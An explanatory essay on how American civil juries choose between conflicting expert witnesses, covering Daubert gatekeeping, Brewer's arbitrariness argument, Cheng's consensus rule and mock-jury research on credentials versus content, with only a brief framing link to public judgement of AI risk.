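# How lay juries judge conflicting scientific and technical experts, and what this suggests about citizens judging AI risk

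## What a civil jury must decide when experts disagree

A civil jury is a group of lay citizens, usually six to twelve, who decide a lawsuit between private parties. They may have to say whether a chemical gave a worker cancer, whether one company's product infringes another's patent, or whether a surgeon's carelessness injured a patient. Much of the evidence in such cases comes from expert witnesses, whose training or experience qualifies them to give opinions and who usually work for one side. These experts often contradict each other, and jurors who have never studied toxicology or electronics must decide between them. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied how jurors do this since the 1950s. Their findings also bear on how well citizens without technical training can judge claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which specialists also disagree about.

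Most countries leave civil suits to judges. The United States still uses juries, and the Seventh Amendment protects the right to one in most federal suits for damages. A court summons citizens from public lists such as voter rolls. The judge and lawyers question them and dismiss those who seem biased, and each side may strike a few more without giving a reason. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites earlier research showing that jurors in long trials are less likely than those in short trials to have a college education or special knowledge of the issues, either because professionals get excused or because lawyers strike people who know the subject. A federal civil jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, but many states accept a large majority, such as nine of twelve votes in California.

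### How the experts come to court

An ordinary witness may report only what he or she perceived. In an example from the Los Angeles Times (1991), an eyewitness can testify that a driver ran a red light but not that the driver was negligent. An expert may state conclusions, even about events he or she never saw.

Each side finds and pays its own experts. *Expert Evidence* (Gross, 1991), which is openly hostile to this practice, contrasts it with the way lawyers find eyewitnesses. Only the few people who happened to see a crash can describe it, so both sides draw on the same witnesses. Either side can compel them to testify, and neither may pay them more than a nominal fee. But a lawyer who needs a medical expert can approach almost any qualified doctor, pay well, and control what information the doctor receives. The main exception is the doctor who treated the victim after the accident, whom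 neither side chose.

The experts in a courtroom are not a fair sample of their profession. If nineteen doctors in twenty would doubt that a fall caused the plaintiff's back pain, the plaintiff's lawyer can call the one who wouldn't, and the jurors still see one doctor on each side.

Lawyers also shape what their experts say. Diamond and Lempert (2025), in *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence*, review a survey, published in 1994, of eighty-five people who had recently testified. In it, 57% agreed that lawyers urge their experts to be less tentative, and 77% agreed that lawyers manipulate them to strengthen favourable testimony and weaken unfavourable testimony. Only 22% agreed that lawyers try to get experts to testify to things that lack a scientific basis. In an earlier pilot survey, most experts earned less than 5% of their income from such work, so most were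 not full-time "hired guns". The samples are small and old, but they suggest that lawyers more often distort experts' emphasis and confidence than push them to make unfounded claims. Laypeople may find distorted emphasis and confidence harder to spot.

Money may also give one side an advantage. Granato, Callister and Pang found in *Expert Asymmetry* that defence experts in securities lawsuits had more prestigious academic backgrounds than plaintiffs' experts and cost at least 36% more per hour.

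In federal cases each side must normally give the other a written report from every expert it expects to call, so the opposing lawyers can prepare. The trial opens with statements from the lawyers, and then the plaintiff (the party who sues) presents witnesses first. In direct examination, the lawyer who hired the expert asks about the expert's training, methods and conclusions. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines, with questions meant to expose scant data, inconsistent earlier statements or the size of the fee. The defendant's experts later go through the same two stages. Jurors therefore hear the rival experts separately, and mostly hear them answer questions that lawyers chose. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that in the federal trials it surveyed, the examination of experts took a median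 of five hours, and the median trial lasted twenty-five hours.

After the lawyers' closing arguments, the judge instructs the jurors on the law, and they deliberate in private. They usually announce who won and how much money is due without giving reasons.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

In most civil cases the standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the plaintiff wins if the jurors find the claim even slightly more likely true than not. If they find the two sides equally convincing, the plaintiff loses, because the plaintiff carries the burden of proof.

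A court must decide a case even when the scientific evidence is inconclusive, while a scientist can wait for more. Diamond and Lempert (2018), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on science and law, cite *Folkes v. Chadd*, an English case of the 1780s about whether an embankment had caused the decay of Wells Harbour. By the third trial, eminent engineers were testifying on both sides. Science still has no definitive answer more than two hundred years later, but the parties needed one in 1783. A verdict for the plaintiff therefore establishes less than a scientific finding would, and a verdict for the defendant may mean only that the evidence was insufficient.

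When a plaintiff blames a substance for a disease, the jury must decide both general causation, which is whether the substance can cause the disease at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this plaintiff's disease. Suppose a kidney disease affects 10 of every 10,000 printers who never handle a certain solvent and 15 of every 10,000 who do. If the studies are sound, the solvent can cause the disease. But about ten of the fifteen sick printers in the exposed group would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that the solvent harmed any one of them is roughly one in three, and a plaintiff with no other evidence should lose. If there were 30 cases in the exposed group instead, the chance would be two in three, and the same plaintiff should win. Experts can then dispute whether this printer was typical, since heavy exposure would raise the estimate and a family history of the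 disease would lower it.

A jury can therefore get the science right and still rule against a person whom the substance harmed. A jury can also find that a product harmed one person while the general science is unsettled. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) quotes the judge in one trial over the weedkiller Roundup, who accepted that the jury had found it more likely than not that the product caused one man's cancer, while "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether its active ingredient causes that cancer at all.

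### The judge as gatekeeper

Jurors do not hear every expert a lawyer wants to call. The judge first decides whether the testimony is reliable enough to admit, which lawyers call gatekeeping. The best-known early test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington required that the scientific principle behind the testimony have "gained general acceptance" in its field. Cox (2026), in *Judging What Jurors Know*, recounts the main complaint against the test, that it could exclude valid but new work.

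In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test in the federal courts. The plaintiffs blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Gross's *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* describes how the plaintiffs produced sworn statements from eight experts when the company asked the trial court to end the case without a trial. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, requires the trial judge to check whether an expert's methods are scientifically valid, but it did not decide whether Bendectin causes birth defects. It suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether the field accepts it.

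In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court told appeals courts to defer to a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony unless it was an abuse of discretion. The Court also allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to engineers and other technical experts.

A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made the test more explicit. The side offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The drafting committee complained that many judges had left gaps in an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh when they should have ruled on them first. The judge thus uses the same "more likely than not"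 threshold as the jury, but to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to hear, not whether it is correct. State courts set their own rules, and most have abandoned *Frye*, though Pennsylvania, for one, has kept a version of it for novel science.

Judges seem to have become stricter after *Daubert*. Krafka and her colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in 1991 and 1998, and the later group was more likely to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. Only about half of the judges answered the second survey. It is harder to say whether the stricter screening is also better. Hans cites a study in which just 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology, so the judges who screen the evidence are mostly non-experts, as jurors are.

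Because judges screen expert testimony, verdicts don't show how jurors would handle unscreened claims. A plaintiff whose only expert on causation fails the admissibility test will usually lose before a jury sits, so jurors mostly see disputes in which a judge has found experts on both sides fit to testify.

### Learned Hand's question

Courts sometimes used experts as jurors in the past. Cox writes that in fourteenth-century London, juries of guild members decided whether someone had broken the rules of their trade, and that merchants later served as jurors in commercial disputes because they knew the business. By the nineteenth century, experts usually testified as witnesses before an ordinary jury.

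In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later one of the country's most admired judges, asked how jurors can "judge between two statements each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign" to their own. He added that courts need experts only because jurors are incompetent for the task. Cleverer jurors would not remove the problem, since anyone who could check an epidemiologist's calculations would have little need of the epidemiologist. Jurors who cannot check them must rely on something else, perhaps the expert's manner or how well the testimony stood up to cross-examination.

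*Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985) shows how that reliance can go wrong. A judge decided the case without a jury, so he had to write down his reasons. Katie Wells was born with severe birth defects, which her family blamed on a spermicide her mother had used. The judge, Marvin Shoob, explained that he weighed each expert's background, consistency, "demeanor and tone", and possible motives. He found the family's main expert balanced and open. He gave little weight to a distinguished epidemiologist for the defence, partly because he sounded less certain under cross-examination than before. The family won $5.1 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $4.7 million.

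Gross considers the decision plainly wrong. Research had found birth defects no more common among the babies of women who used spermicides, and a Food and Drug Administration panel had reviewed that research two years earlier and seen no need for a warning. None of the family's successful experts was an epidemiologist. The defence experts had conceded that nobody could rule out a small increase in risk, but that possibility falls far short of a preponderance of the evidence. Even if the small increase were real, most cases would still have some other cause, by the same arithmetic as in the solvent example. Gross chose *Wells* because its error was so visible, not as proof that such errors are common. The case does show that a careful and conscientious listener can follow the accepted way of weighing witnesses and still reach a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

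A partial answer to Hand is that jurors may need to understand the science only well enough to settle the dispute, not as well as an expert does. Hans recalls a trade secrets trial, described by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet all but one leaned towards a verdict Lempert thought sensible. This answer helps when a case depends on something other than the science, but it would not have helped in *Wells*.

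### How often jurors face the question

The standard count is Gross's analysis of 529 civil trials that ended in jury verdicts in California state courts in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of the trials. In 63% both sides had experts, and in 57% the opposing experts came from the same general field, so most of these juries had to choose between, say, one doctor and another. Experts testified in 97% of the medical malpractice trials, with an average of five per trial, and in every trial over a defective product.

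Newer figures are less complete. The 1998 federal survey asked judges about their most recent civil trial with an expert, so it doesn't show how many trials have none. Both sides called experts in 73% of the trials it covered, almost the same share as in the California trials that had any experts, and the trials averaged 4.31 experts each. *Expert Prevalence, Persuasion and Price* (Jurs, 2016) reports that 135 experts testified in 33 civil cases in an urban Iowa county in 2012, about four per case. These figures don't suggest that conflict between experts has become rare.

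Most of this conflict between experts is routine, however. Half of the California experts were medical doctors. In the federal trials, chemists, toxicologists and other scientific specialists made up under 8% of the experts, and the most common issues were the extent of an injury and its cause. Disputes at the edge of scientific knowledge, which more closely resemble the argument over AI risk, are a small part of what juries hear.

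### Five ways to study juries

It is hard to assess how well jurors choose because many cases have no single correct verdict. As Hans points out, the outcome depends partly on which witnesses the jurors believe and how they interpret the facts. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, describe five methods that researchers have used instead of checking verdicts against a correct answer.

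The first method is to search archives of verdicts for patterns. These archives cover many real cases but usually record only a few facts about each, often leaving out the strength of the evidence, which may matter most. Many are also commercial newsletters that depend on lawyers to report their own cases. In one comparison with official court data, such newsletters had about the right share of plaintiffs' wins but too many large awards. Gross's California count comes from one of these newsletters, so his exact percentages should be treated with some caution, though the bias would have to be very large for opposing experts to actually be unusual.

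Researchers can also interview jurors after the trial. Jurors saw what happened in the jury room, but they have to reconstruct it from memory, and they are better at recalling what people discussed than at explaining what changed the verdict. An account is more reliable when most members of the same jury give it independently.

By far the most common method is the mock jury study, an experiment in which participants read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict. The researcher can change one feature, such as the expert's credentials, and hold everything else constant, which no real trial permits. But the simulations are less realistic than trials. Cooper and colleagues, for example, showed fifty-four people a one-hour video of an invented lawsuit over cancer and industrial chemicals. The video included opening statements, one expert for each side and instructions from a judge, but no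 cross-examination, and the participants answered without deliberating. Diamond and Salerno cite evidence that results often hold up across more and less realistic simulations, but add that nobody knows how closely even the elaborate ones match real juries. Experiments in actual courtrooms avoid this problem, but few courts allow them.

Researchers can rarely study juries by listening to real deliberations. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led a large study of juries at the University of Chicago in the 1950s, recorded several. When someone played one of the tapes at a conference of judges, the uproar led Congress and most state legislatures to ban such recordings. The main exception is a set of fifty civil trials that researchers filmed in one Arizona county. These recordings show jurors' reasoning as it happens, but they cover only one place and only people who agreed to be filmed.

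The last method compares juries with judges. Simply comparing their verdicts is misleading because the parties help choose who decides, so judges and juries hear different kinds of case. Kalven and Zeisel avoided this problem by asking judges who presided over jury trials how they would have decided the same case. They asked the judges to answer before the jury returned its verdict but, unlike some later researchers, did not check that they had. A deeper weakness is that the judge may also be wrong. If a jury had heard *Wells* and found for the family, this method would have counted the verdict as one on which judge and jury agreed.

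## Deferring to an expert and reasoning on the merits

A juror who hears expert testimony can defer to the expert or reason on the merits. Deferring means accepting a conclusion because of who asserts it, without assessing the reasons for it. Reasoning on the merits means accepting or rejecting a conclusion by assessing the evidence and argument for it. The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) draws a similar distinction between two broad ways to choose between conflicting experts, which are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the experts are. It calls the first "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them such an advantage over everyone else.

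Deferring to an expert can be sensible, as it usually is when a patient takes the pills a doctor prescribes. A juror who reasons on the merits by working through the statistics may still get them wrong.

### One verdict by three routes

Suppose a printer with kidney disease sues the maker of a cleaning solvent. His expert cites a study in which 30 of every 10,000 printers who used the solvent had the disease, compared with 10 of every 10,000 who didn't use it. The company's expert replies that the solvent users in the study were fifteen years older on average, and that the disease becomes more common with age. Among printers of the same age, he says, the figures are 12 and 10. The chance that the solvent caused this printer's illness is two in three based on the first pair of figures, but one in six based on the second. Three jurors, Ruth, Daniel and Omar, all vote for the company.

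Ruth votes for the company because its expert is a professor at a famous medical school and she assumes he would know, though she could not repeat his argument. Daniel has never heard of the medical school, but he sees that comparing older people with younger ones would make even a harmless solvent look dangerous. Omar does not follow the figures, but he notices that the printer's expert wrote two years earlier that the same study was too small to prove anything, read only a summary of it before forming his opinion, and earns most of his income from testifying. Omar stops believing him and sides with the other expert by default.

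Ruth defers to an expert, so she would change her vote if the two experts swapped careers but kept their arguments. Daniel reasons on the merits, so the swap would not change his vote. He would change it if the professor kept his post but replaced the point about age with a worthless one, but Ruth would not. Psychologists test a version of the career swap in mock jury studies that vary the expert's credentials.

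Even Daniel takes much on trust. He did not measure anyone's age, and he believes the expert who told him that the two groups differed. He checked for himself whether the conclusion followed from those facts. The definitions of deferring and reasoning on the merits therefore fit particular claims better than whole jurors. Almost every juror defers about the data, but jurors differ in how much of the argument from the data they can check.

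Daniel may also understand less than he thinks. LSU's *Evaluating Expert Witnesses*, an undated university guide, explains that a skilled expert first makes jurors feel they understand the subject, then persuades them that they are deciding independently when they agree with him. If the study had already corrected for age, the professor's point would be worthless, but Daniel might find it just as convincing. This is one reason interviews with jurors are weak evidence of how they decided. Daniel would sincerely report that he understood, and Ruth might have picked up the age argument in the jury room after making up her mind.

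### The cases in between

Omar is harder to classify, because each of his three reasons works differently.

People don't need to know toxicology to see that a study can't be both too small to prove anything and strong enough to prove that a solvent causes disease. A remark in cross-examination that exposes this contradiction can lead Omar to doubt the study, which is reasoning on the merits, or only to doubt the expert, which is judging the speaker.

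His second reason, that the expert had read only a summary, is about the basis for the expert's opinion, so it is a limited form of reasoning on the merits. It can show that an opinion rests on too little, whoever holds it. But a juror who learns that an expert read all the studies still doesn't know whether they support the expert's opinion.

When jurors discount an expert for being paid, they are relying on what psychologists call a peripheral cue, a feature of the speaker or the delivery that a listener uses in place of assessing the content. The size of a fee has no bearing on what a solvent does to kidneys, but it can still be sensible to consider it, since a witness who would say the same thing whether or not it was true gives little evidence by saying it. If the other side's expert charges just as much, though, the fee gives no reason to prefer either.

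Omar had reasons for rejecting one expert, but he accepted the other's conclusion without assessing it, so he still deferred, although more carefully than Ruth.

### What each model demands of a trial

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether experts should educate jurors or jurors should defer to experts, and they favoured education. Jurors are usually meant to understand the evidence, deliberate on it and reach a rational conclusion, but those who defer hand part of that work to a witness.

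If a trial is meant to educate jurors, they need to hear the expert's reasons as well as the conclusion. The expert must explain the method and show them the data in terms they can follow, and the judge must allow time for this. If nobody can teach the point to ordinary people in the time available, the testimony serves no good purpose under this model.

If jurors are to defer to an expert, a trial can skip most of the explanation, but it must give them an expert worth deferring to. Two experts who disagree, each chosen and paid by one side's lawyers, don't meet that need. The court would have to find a neutral expert, or at least tell jurors how each witness is regarded in their profession. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, goes further and proposes a permanent office of scientists within the federal courts, who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it.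 Dillon thinks a court, as an institution, could come much closer to mastering every science than any judge or juror could.

American trials combine deference to experts with reasoning on the merits. They rely on cross-examination to expose bad reasoning, which makes sense only if jurors can follow the reasoning. Yet the federal rules let experts state an opinion without first setting out the data behind it, and let them rely on material that would be inadmissible. Dillon explains that jurors may hear about that material only if its value in helping them assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. Jurors may therefore have to judge an opinion without seeing everything it is based on.

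### Brewer's argument that the choice is arbitrary

The best-known attack on how jurors choose between experts is Brewer's *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). Brewer thinks courts do something uncomfortably similar to asking laypeople to settle a dispute in mathematics. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, as Wiles had recently claimed. Each group has heard the other's reasons and remains unconvinced, so a dozen people who are not mathematicians listen to both and decide.

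His argument runs as follows:

1. A legal decision that depends on choosing one expert over another is legitimate only if there are good grounds for the choice.
2. Jurors cannot assess the science for themselves.
3. The substitutes they use, such as credentials, reputation and demeanour, do not supply good grounds when both sides have them.
4. The choice is therefore arbitrary, and a verdict that depends on it is unjustified.

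Brewer calls the requirement in the first premise "intellectual due process". Dillon explains it by imagining a court that flips a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. The coin would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept the verdict, even when the coin was right. Brewer objects to how jurors reach a verdict, so evidence that juries are often right would not fully answer the objection.

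One reply is that a court doesn't need to flip a coin, because the burden of proof already settles a tie in the defendant's favour. The law fixed that outcome in advance, so it isn't arbitrary. But a company being sued could then win almost any scientific case by hiring one well-qualified expert to disagree. Jurors would also have to recognise that they can't tell which expert is right, and Brewer is worried about jurors who choose anyway. The first premise therefore still seems to hold despite this reply.

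The premise that jurors cannot assess the science is easier to attack. Brewer partly assumes it by defining the laypeople in his model as unable to understand the experts' arguments. In real trials, the jurors' ability and the difficulty of the arguments vary. Richard Lempert, who reviewed accounts of thirteen complex trials, points out that a fair verdict may require much less understanding than a scientist has. Daniel could not have designed the study of printers, but he only had to see that age might explain its result. Fermat's Last Theorem is a misleading comparison in this respect, because judging Wiles's proof requires a great deal of advanced mathematics, while a lawsuit may depend on one step that a good teacher can explain, although not every lawsuit does.

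How much knowledge Brewer requires also matters. In his introduction, he writes that the person choosing between experts must understand the aims and methods of science, in a special sense he goes on to define. Dillon reads him as requiring expertise in the particular field. If a sound general grasp of how studies go wrong is enough, some jurors already have it and a trial could teach it to others. But if the choice requires expertise in the field, only toxicologists can judge between toxicologists, and no ordinary jury or judge could qualify.

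In Dillon's account, Brewer objects to each of the substitutes. General rules of rationality, such as not contradicting oneself, catch few mistakes, because most errors in something like a statistical analysis are too subtle for a layperson to notice. A persuasive manner has no particular connection with being right. Credentials raise two difficulties. The first is that a layperson can't tell which credentials matter without relying on other experts, whose credentials must be checked in the same way, and so on without end. The second is that opposing experts often have similarly good credentials. Dillon considers the second difficulty more serious, because people have workable ways of recognising a genuine expert.

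However, jurors can judge an expert on more than a CV and a manner of speaking. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophy paper on how laypeople should decide which of two rival experts is more credible. It suggests considering, among other things, how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, what interests each has in the matter, and how often each has been right before. Two experts with equal credentials may differ on all of these. Combining several weak signs can also make a juror's judgment more accurate. If three signs each point to the right expert six times in ten, independently of one another, a juror who follows the majority of them will be right about 65% of the time. That would be poor accuracy for a scientist, but it is better than chance, and the civil standard of proof requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

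This reply works less well in court than outside it, because lawyers choose experts with such signs in mind. A lawyer with a weak case has good reason to hire an impressive professor, so a sign that is fairly reliable elsewhere may be useless or even misleading in a trial. Jurors also tend not to see the most informative sign, how many other experts agree, because each side calls its own experts.

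In *No Need to Toss a Coin*, Ribeiro gives a more modest reply to Brewer and other sceptics. He agrees that no criterion or set of criteria will tell a layperson which expert to believe in every case, but denies that jurors need one. What makes testimony reliable varies by kind of testimony and, within a kind, over time, so jurors may have good grounds for choosing between experts in some trials but not in others.

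Another objection is that experts may not be the special problem Brewer takes them to be. *Is Expert Evidence Really Different?* (Schauer and Spellman, 2013) argues against the law's habit of treating expert testimony with more suspicion than other evidence. Courts do this mainly because they fear jurors will overvalue it. Schauer and Spellman reply that this is an empirical claim that may be false, and that it depends on an unstated comparison with eyewitnesses, whom jurors may also overvalue. They give the example of a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, who had written that a 13% error rate would probably be too high for a court to admit lie detector results. They accept that he was right about the current law, but courts don't normally ask for an eyewitness's error rate.

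This is a better argument against strict gatekeeping than against Brewer. Jurors do judge eyewitnesses by their consistency, manner and motives, much as Omar judged the printer's expert. But they also know from their own lives that people see badly in the dark and misremember frightening events, so they have some idea of when to doubt an eyewitness. Few have comparable experience of epidemiology. If jurors also judge eyewitnesses badly, Brewer's problem remains and extends to more kinds of evidence than he claimed.

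Brewer's argument is strong for trials in which the experts are well matched, the technical dispute is too hard to teach the jury, and no other evidence favours one side. In such a trial, the jury's choice is probably arbitrary. The argument can't show how many trials are like that.

### Deferring to the field instead of the witness

Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, agrees that neither judges nor jurors are competent to assess the science, but he thinks courts can avoid asking them to. He would scrap the *Daubert* framework and have jurors decide, for example, whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether the drug does cause it. If the community believes it, the court would treat it as established.

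Evans (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, a reply to Cheng, quotes Cheng's reasons. Cheng argues that any individual expert may be biased, careless or mistaken. An expert's word therefore deserves deference only as evidence of what the whole field would say, because the field's members have spent their careers building up its knowledge. Cheng adds that a layperson is "perfectly competent" to find out what a group of people believes. Jurors would thus reason on the merits about what toxicologists believe about solvents, and then defer to that belief.

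The old *Frye* test also depended on the field's views, but the judge applied it, and only to the principle behind the testimony. Under Cheng's rule, the jury would ask whether the field accepts the conclusion. The rule would probably have changed the result in *Wells*, since the judge would have had to ask what the relevant scientists believed about spermicides instead of which witness sounded more balanced. Evans notes that courts already do something similar in medical malpractice cases, where they rely on doctors to say whether a treatment decision was reasonable.

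Evans, a sociologist who studies expertise, likes the idea of deferring to a consensus but doubts that jurors can reliably identify one. Whether a consensus exists depends on how one words the claim. Toxicologists might agree that a solvent is linked to kidney damage but not that it causes the damage. It also depends on whom one asks, since toxicologists and epidemiologists may each have a consensus and the two may conflict. People outside science may have relevant knowledge too, for example from years of working with a product. Each side could hire experts to dispute all of this, leaving jurors to choose between rival accounts of what a field believes. To choose, they would need the everyday skills for spotting liars. Cheng himself considers those skills nearly useless for judging scientific testimony, and Evans thinks they work badly both for that and for choosing between the rival accounts.

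Evans would therefore keep a hearing before trial but change its purpose, so that the judge determines what the relevant fields agree on. DNA identification is his example of a strong consensus. The judge would tell the jury to treat its reliability as established, and neither side could call a witness to deny it, though a party could still argue that someone had contaminated the sample. Fingerprint identification is his example of a partial consensus, because examiners vouch for it while many academics say its reliability remains unproven. The judge would tell the jury who holds each view. Evans admits that judges are laypeople too, but he expects them to improve with practice, which jurors who serve once cannot do. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, likewise give the task to judges.

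Schachtman (2022) rejects Cheng's consensus rule altogether. In a legal blog post, *Cheng's Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses*, he objects that it would reduce science to an informal poll, with partisan witnesses reporting the results. In a second post, *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, he adds that consensus statements are often missing or weak, and he defends the judge's role as gatekeeper. The law has since moved in his direction, because the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 pushes judges further into deciding whether expert testimony is reliable, which Cheng thinks they can't do.

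A weak or missing consensus would hurt plaintiffs most. Scientists usually require stronger evidence than civil courts do to conclude that a chemical causes a disease. Suppose most toxicologists think it 60% likely that the solvent damages kidneys but would not yet conclude that it does. The printer could then fail to prove general causation under Cheng's rule, even though 60% would meet the preponderance standard. Dillon makes a similar complaint about *Frye*. Jurors could instead ask what scientists in the field consider more likely than not, but scientists rarely state their views in that form. There would also be no consensus on what made one particular printer ill, so jurors would still need experts on specific causation, who could contradict each other.

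## Whether jurors follow credentials or content

Ruth sided with the company's expert because he was a professor at a famous medical school, and Daniel did so because he understood the point about age. Psychologists developed a general theory of persuasion to explain when people behave like Ruth and when they behave like Daniel, and later tested it on mock jurors.

### The two routes to persuasion

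In the 1980s Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, proposed that a message can persuade people in two ways. In central processing, listeners examine the arguments, so a strong argument persuades them more than a weak one. In peripheral processing, they skip most of that examination and rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. People use peripheral processing when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the message.

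Cooper and colleagues cite experiments on both conditions. In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague played people a message in favour of comprehensive exams for final-year students. They told some listeners that a national commission on higher education had prepared it, and others that a high-school class had. The source strongly influenced listeners the exams would not affect, while those they would affect judged the message by the quality of its arguments. Ten years later, Chaiken and a colleague varied how hard a message was to understand. People judged the easy version by its content and the hard version by the apparent expertise of its source.

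*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) describes two versions of the theory. In Petty and Cacioppo's version people take one route or the other, while in Chaiken's they can take both at once. Chaiken's version seems more realistic for a trial, since a juror might follow most of a toxicologist's argument and rely on his title for the rest.

Most jurors want to reach the right verdict, so the theory's predictions for a trial depend mainly on their ability to follow the testimony. If they can follow it, a flaw in the argument should lose an expert votes, but a modest CV should not. If the testimony is too hard, the CV should matter and jurors may miss the flaw. On this view, the same juror could behave like Daniel when a doctor explains a broken leg and like Ruth when a biochemist explains a tumour.

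Credentials count as a peripheral cue, but judges still tell jurors to consider them, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

### The PCB experiment

Cooper and colleagues ran the best-known test of these predictions on jurors. They used a video in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. The company admitted he had been exposed to PCBs at work, so the only question was whether they had caused his illness. A biochemist testified that they had, and an epidemiologist testified for the company.

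The researchers made four versions of the video, which differed only in the biochemist. He used either fairly plain English, such as "liver disease", or technical language, such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two scripts conveyed the same information. But in the sample the paper prints, only the plain version mentions disease in humans.

His credentials were also either strong or moderate. In the strong version, he had degrees from prestigious universities, had published forty-five articles on cancer, and edited a biology journal. In the moderate version, he had studied at obscure institutions, taught at a large state university, and had published much less. He was a professor in both versions, so the contrast was much milder than the one between a national commission and a high-school class. The company's expert always had strong credentials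 and used technical language.

| Biochemist's language | His credentials | Mock jurors | Voted for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Moderate | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Moderate | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials won the biochemist more votes only when he used technical language. When he spoke plainly, the expert with the weaker CV did somewhat better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who could not follow the science relied on the CV instead.

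These percentages are very rough because the groups were so small. They imply that eleven of twelve mock jurors voted for the worker in the first group and ten of sixteen in the second. In the group of twelve, one person changing sides would move the result by eight percentage points. The results are compatible with a true rate of about 62% to almost 100% in the first group and about 35% to 85% in the second.

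The paper's main significance test also looks wrong. It gives a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce the gap between the first two groups. The same test on eleven of twelve against ten of sixteen gives about 0.09, or 0.18 counting gaps in either direction. The more important test is whether credentials mattered more for technical testimony than for plain testimony. That result holds up better, at about 0.04, although the paper reports it as below 0.01. Even these figures are slightly too low, because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to a version of the video, and there were only nineteen sessions.

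The estimates of causation are stronger evidence. The biochemist presented the same studies in the same technical language, yet the average estimate fell from 96% to 49% when he had a weaker CV. A drop that large would be hard to explain if the mock jurors had been judging only the content.

But some of the results fit the theory poorly. The eminent biochemist persuaded more people when he used jargon than when he used plain English, although plain English should have made a sound argument easier to appreciate. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people expect a distinguished scientist to sound technical and react badly when he doesn't, but they call this speculation.

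Credentials alone also do not explain why the first group favoured the worker so strongly. Both experts in that version had excellent credentials and spoke in jargon, so mock jurors who could only compare CVs should have been undecided, and the burden of proof should then have favoured the company. Something else must have drawn them to the worker's side, perhaps sympathy or the content of his case. Jurors who saw the weaker CV may have taken it as a reason to doubt a case they would otherwise have accepted.

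The experiment also did not show that jargon stopped people from understanding. The mock jurors averaged 7.27 correct answers on ten true-or-false questions, where guessing would average five, and the four groups did not differ. Cooper and colleagues think that scores were too high for differences to appear. Remembering what a witness said is also easier than judging whether it supports his conclusion, so the jargon may have made only the judging harder.

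The experiment is therefore fair evidence that credentials can change votes when testimony is hard to follow, but it gives little indication of how often or by how much. It also left out cross-examination and deliberation. Diamond and Salerno think that omitting cross-examination can weaken such experiments. Cooper and colleagues thought deliberation might either reduce or increase the influence of credentials. Jurors might realise that they had no better reason than the CV, or those who had followed the argument might fall back on the CV too when others disagreed with them.

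### Fees, experience and other cues

Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus followed up in 2000 with *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, which examined experts' pay and how often they testify, as well as their credentials. A "hired gun" is an expert who seems to testify for a living and to say whatever the client needs. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of this research, mock jurors rely more on an expert's pay and frequency of testifying when the language is complex. Peripheral cues can therefore count against an expert as well as for him, since jurors who can't follow a professor's testimony may be won over by his title but put off by his fee.

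*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) tested what makes jurors trust forensic science, first online and then in a realistic simulation with actual jurors or adults eligible to serve. The examiner's background and experience strongly and consistently affected how convincing people found the evidence. Whether anyone had scientifically tested the method had some effect online but none in the realistic simulation. This result suggests that jurors attend less to content as an experiment becomes more like a trial.

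The comparison with toxicology is imperfect, though. A forensic examiner may have to judge by eye whether two marks match, so experience can be part of what makes the result reliable. When a biochemist testifies about a rat study that someone else ran, the biochemist's job title has no effect on the study's results.

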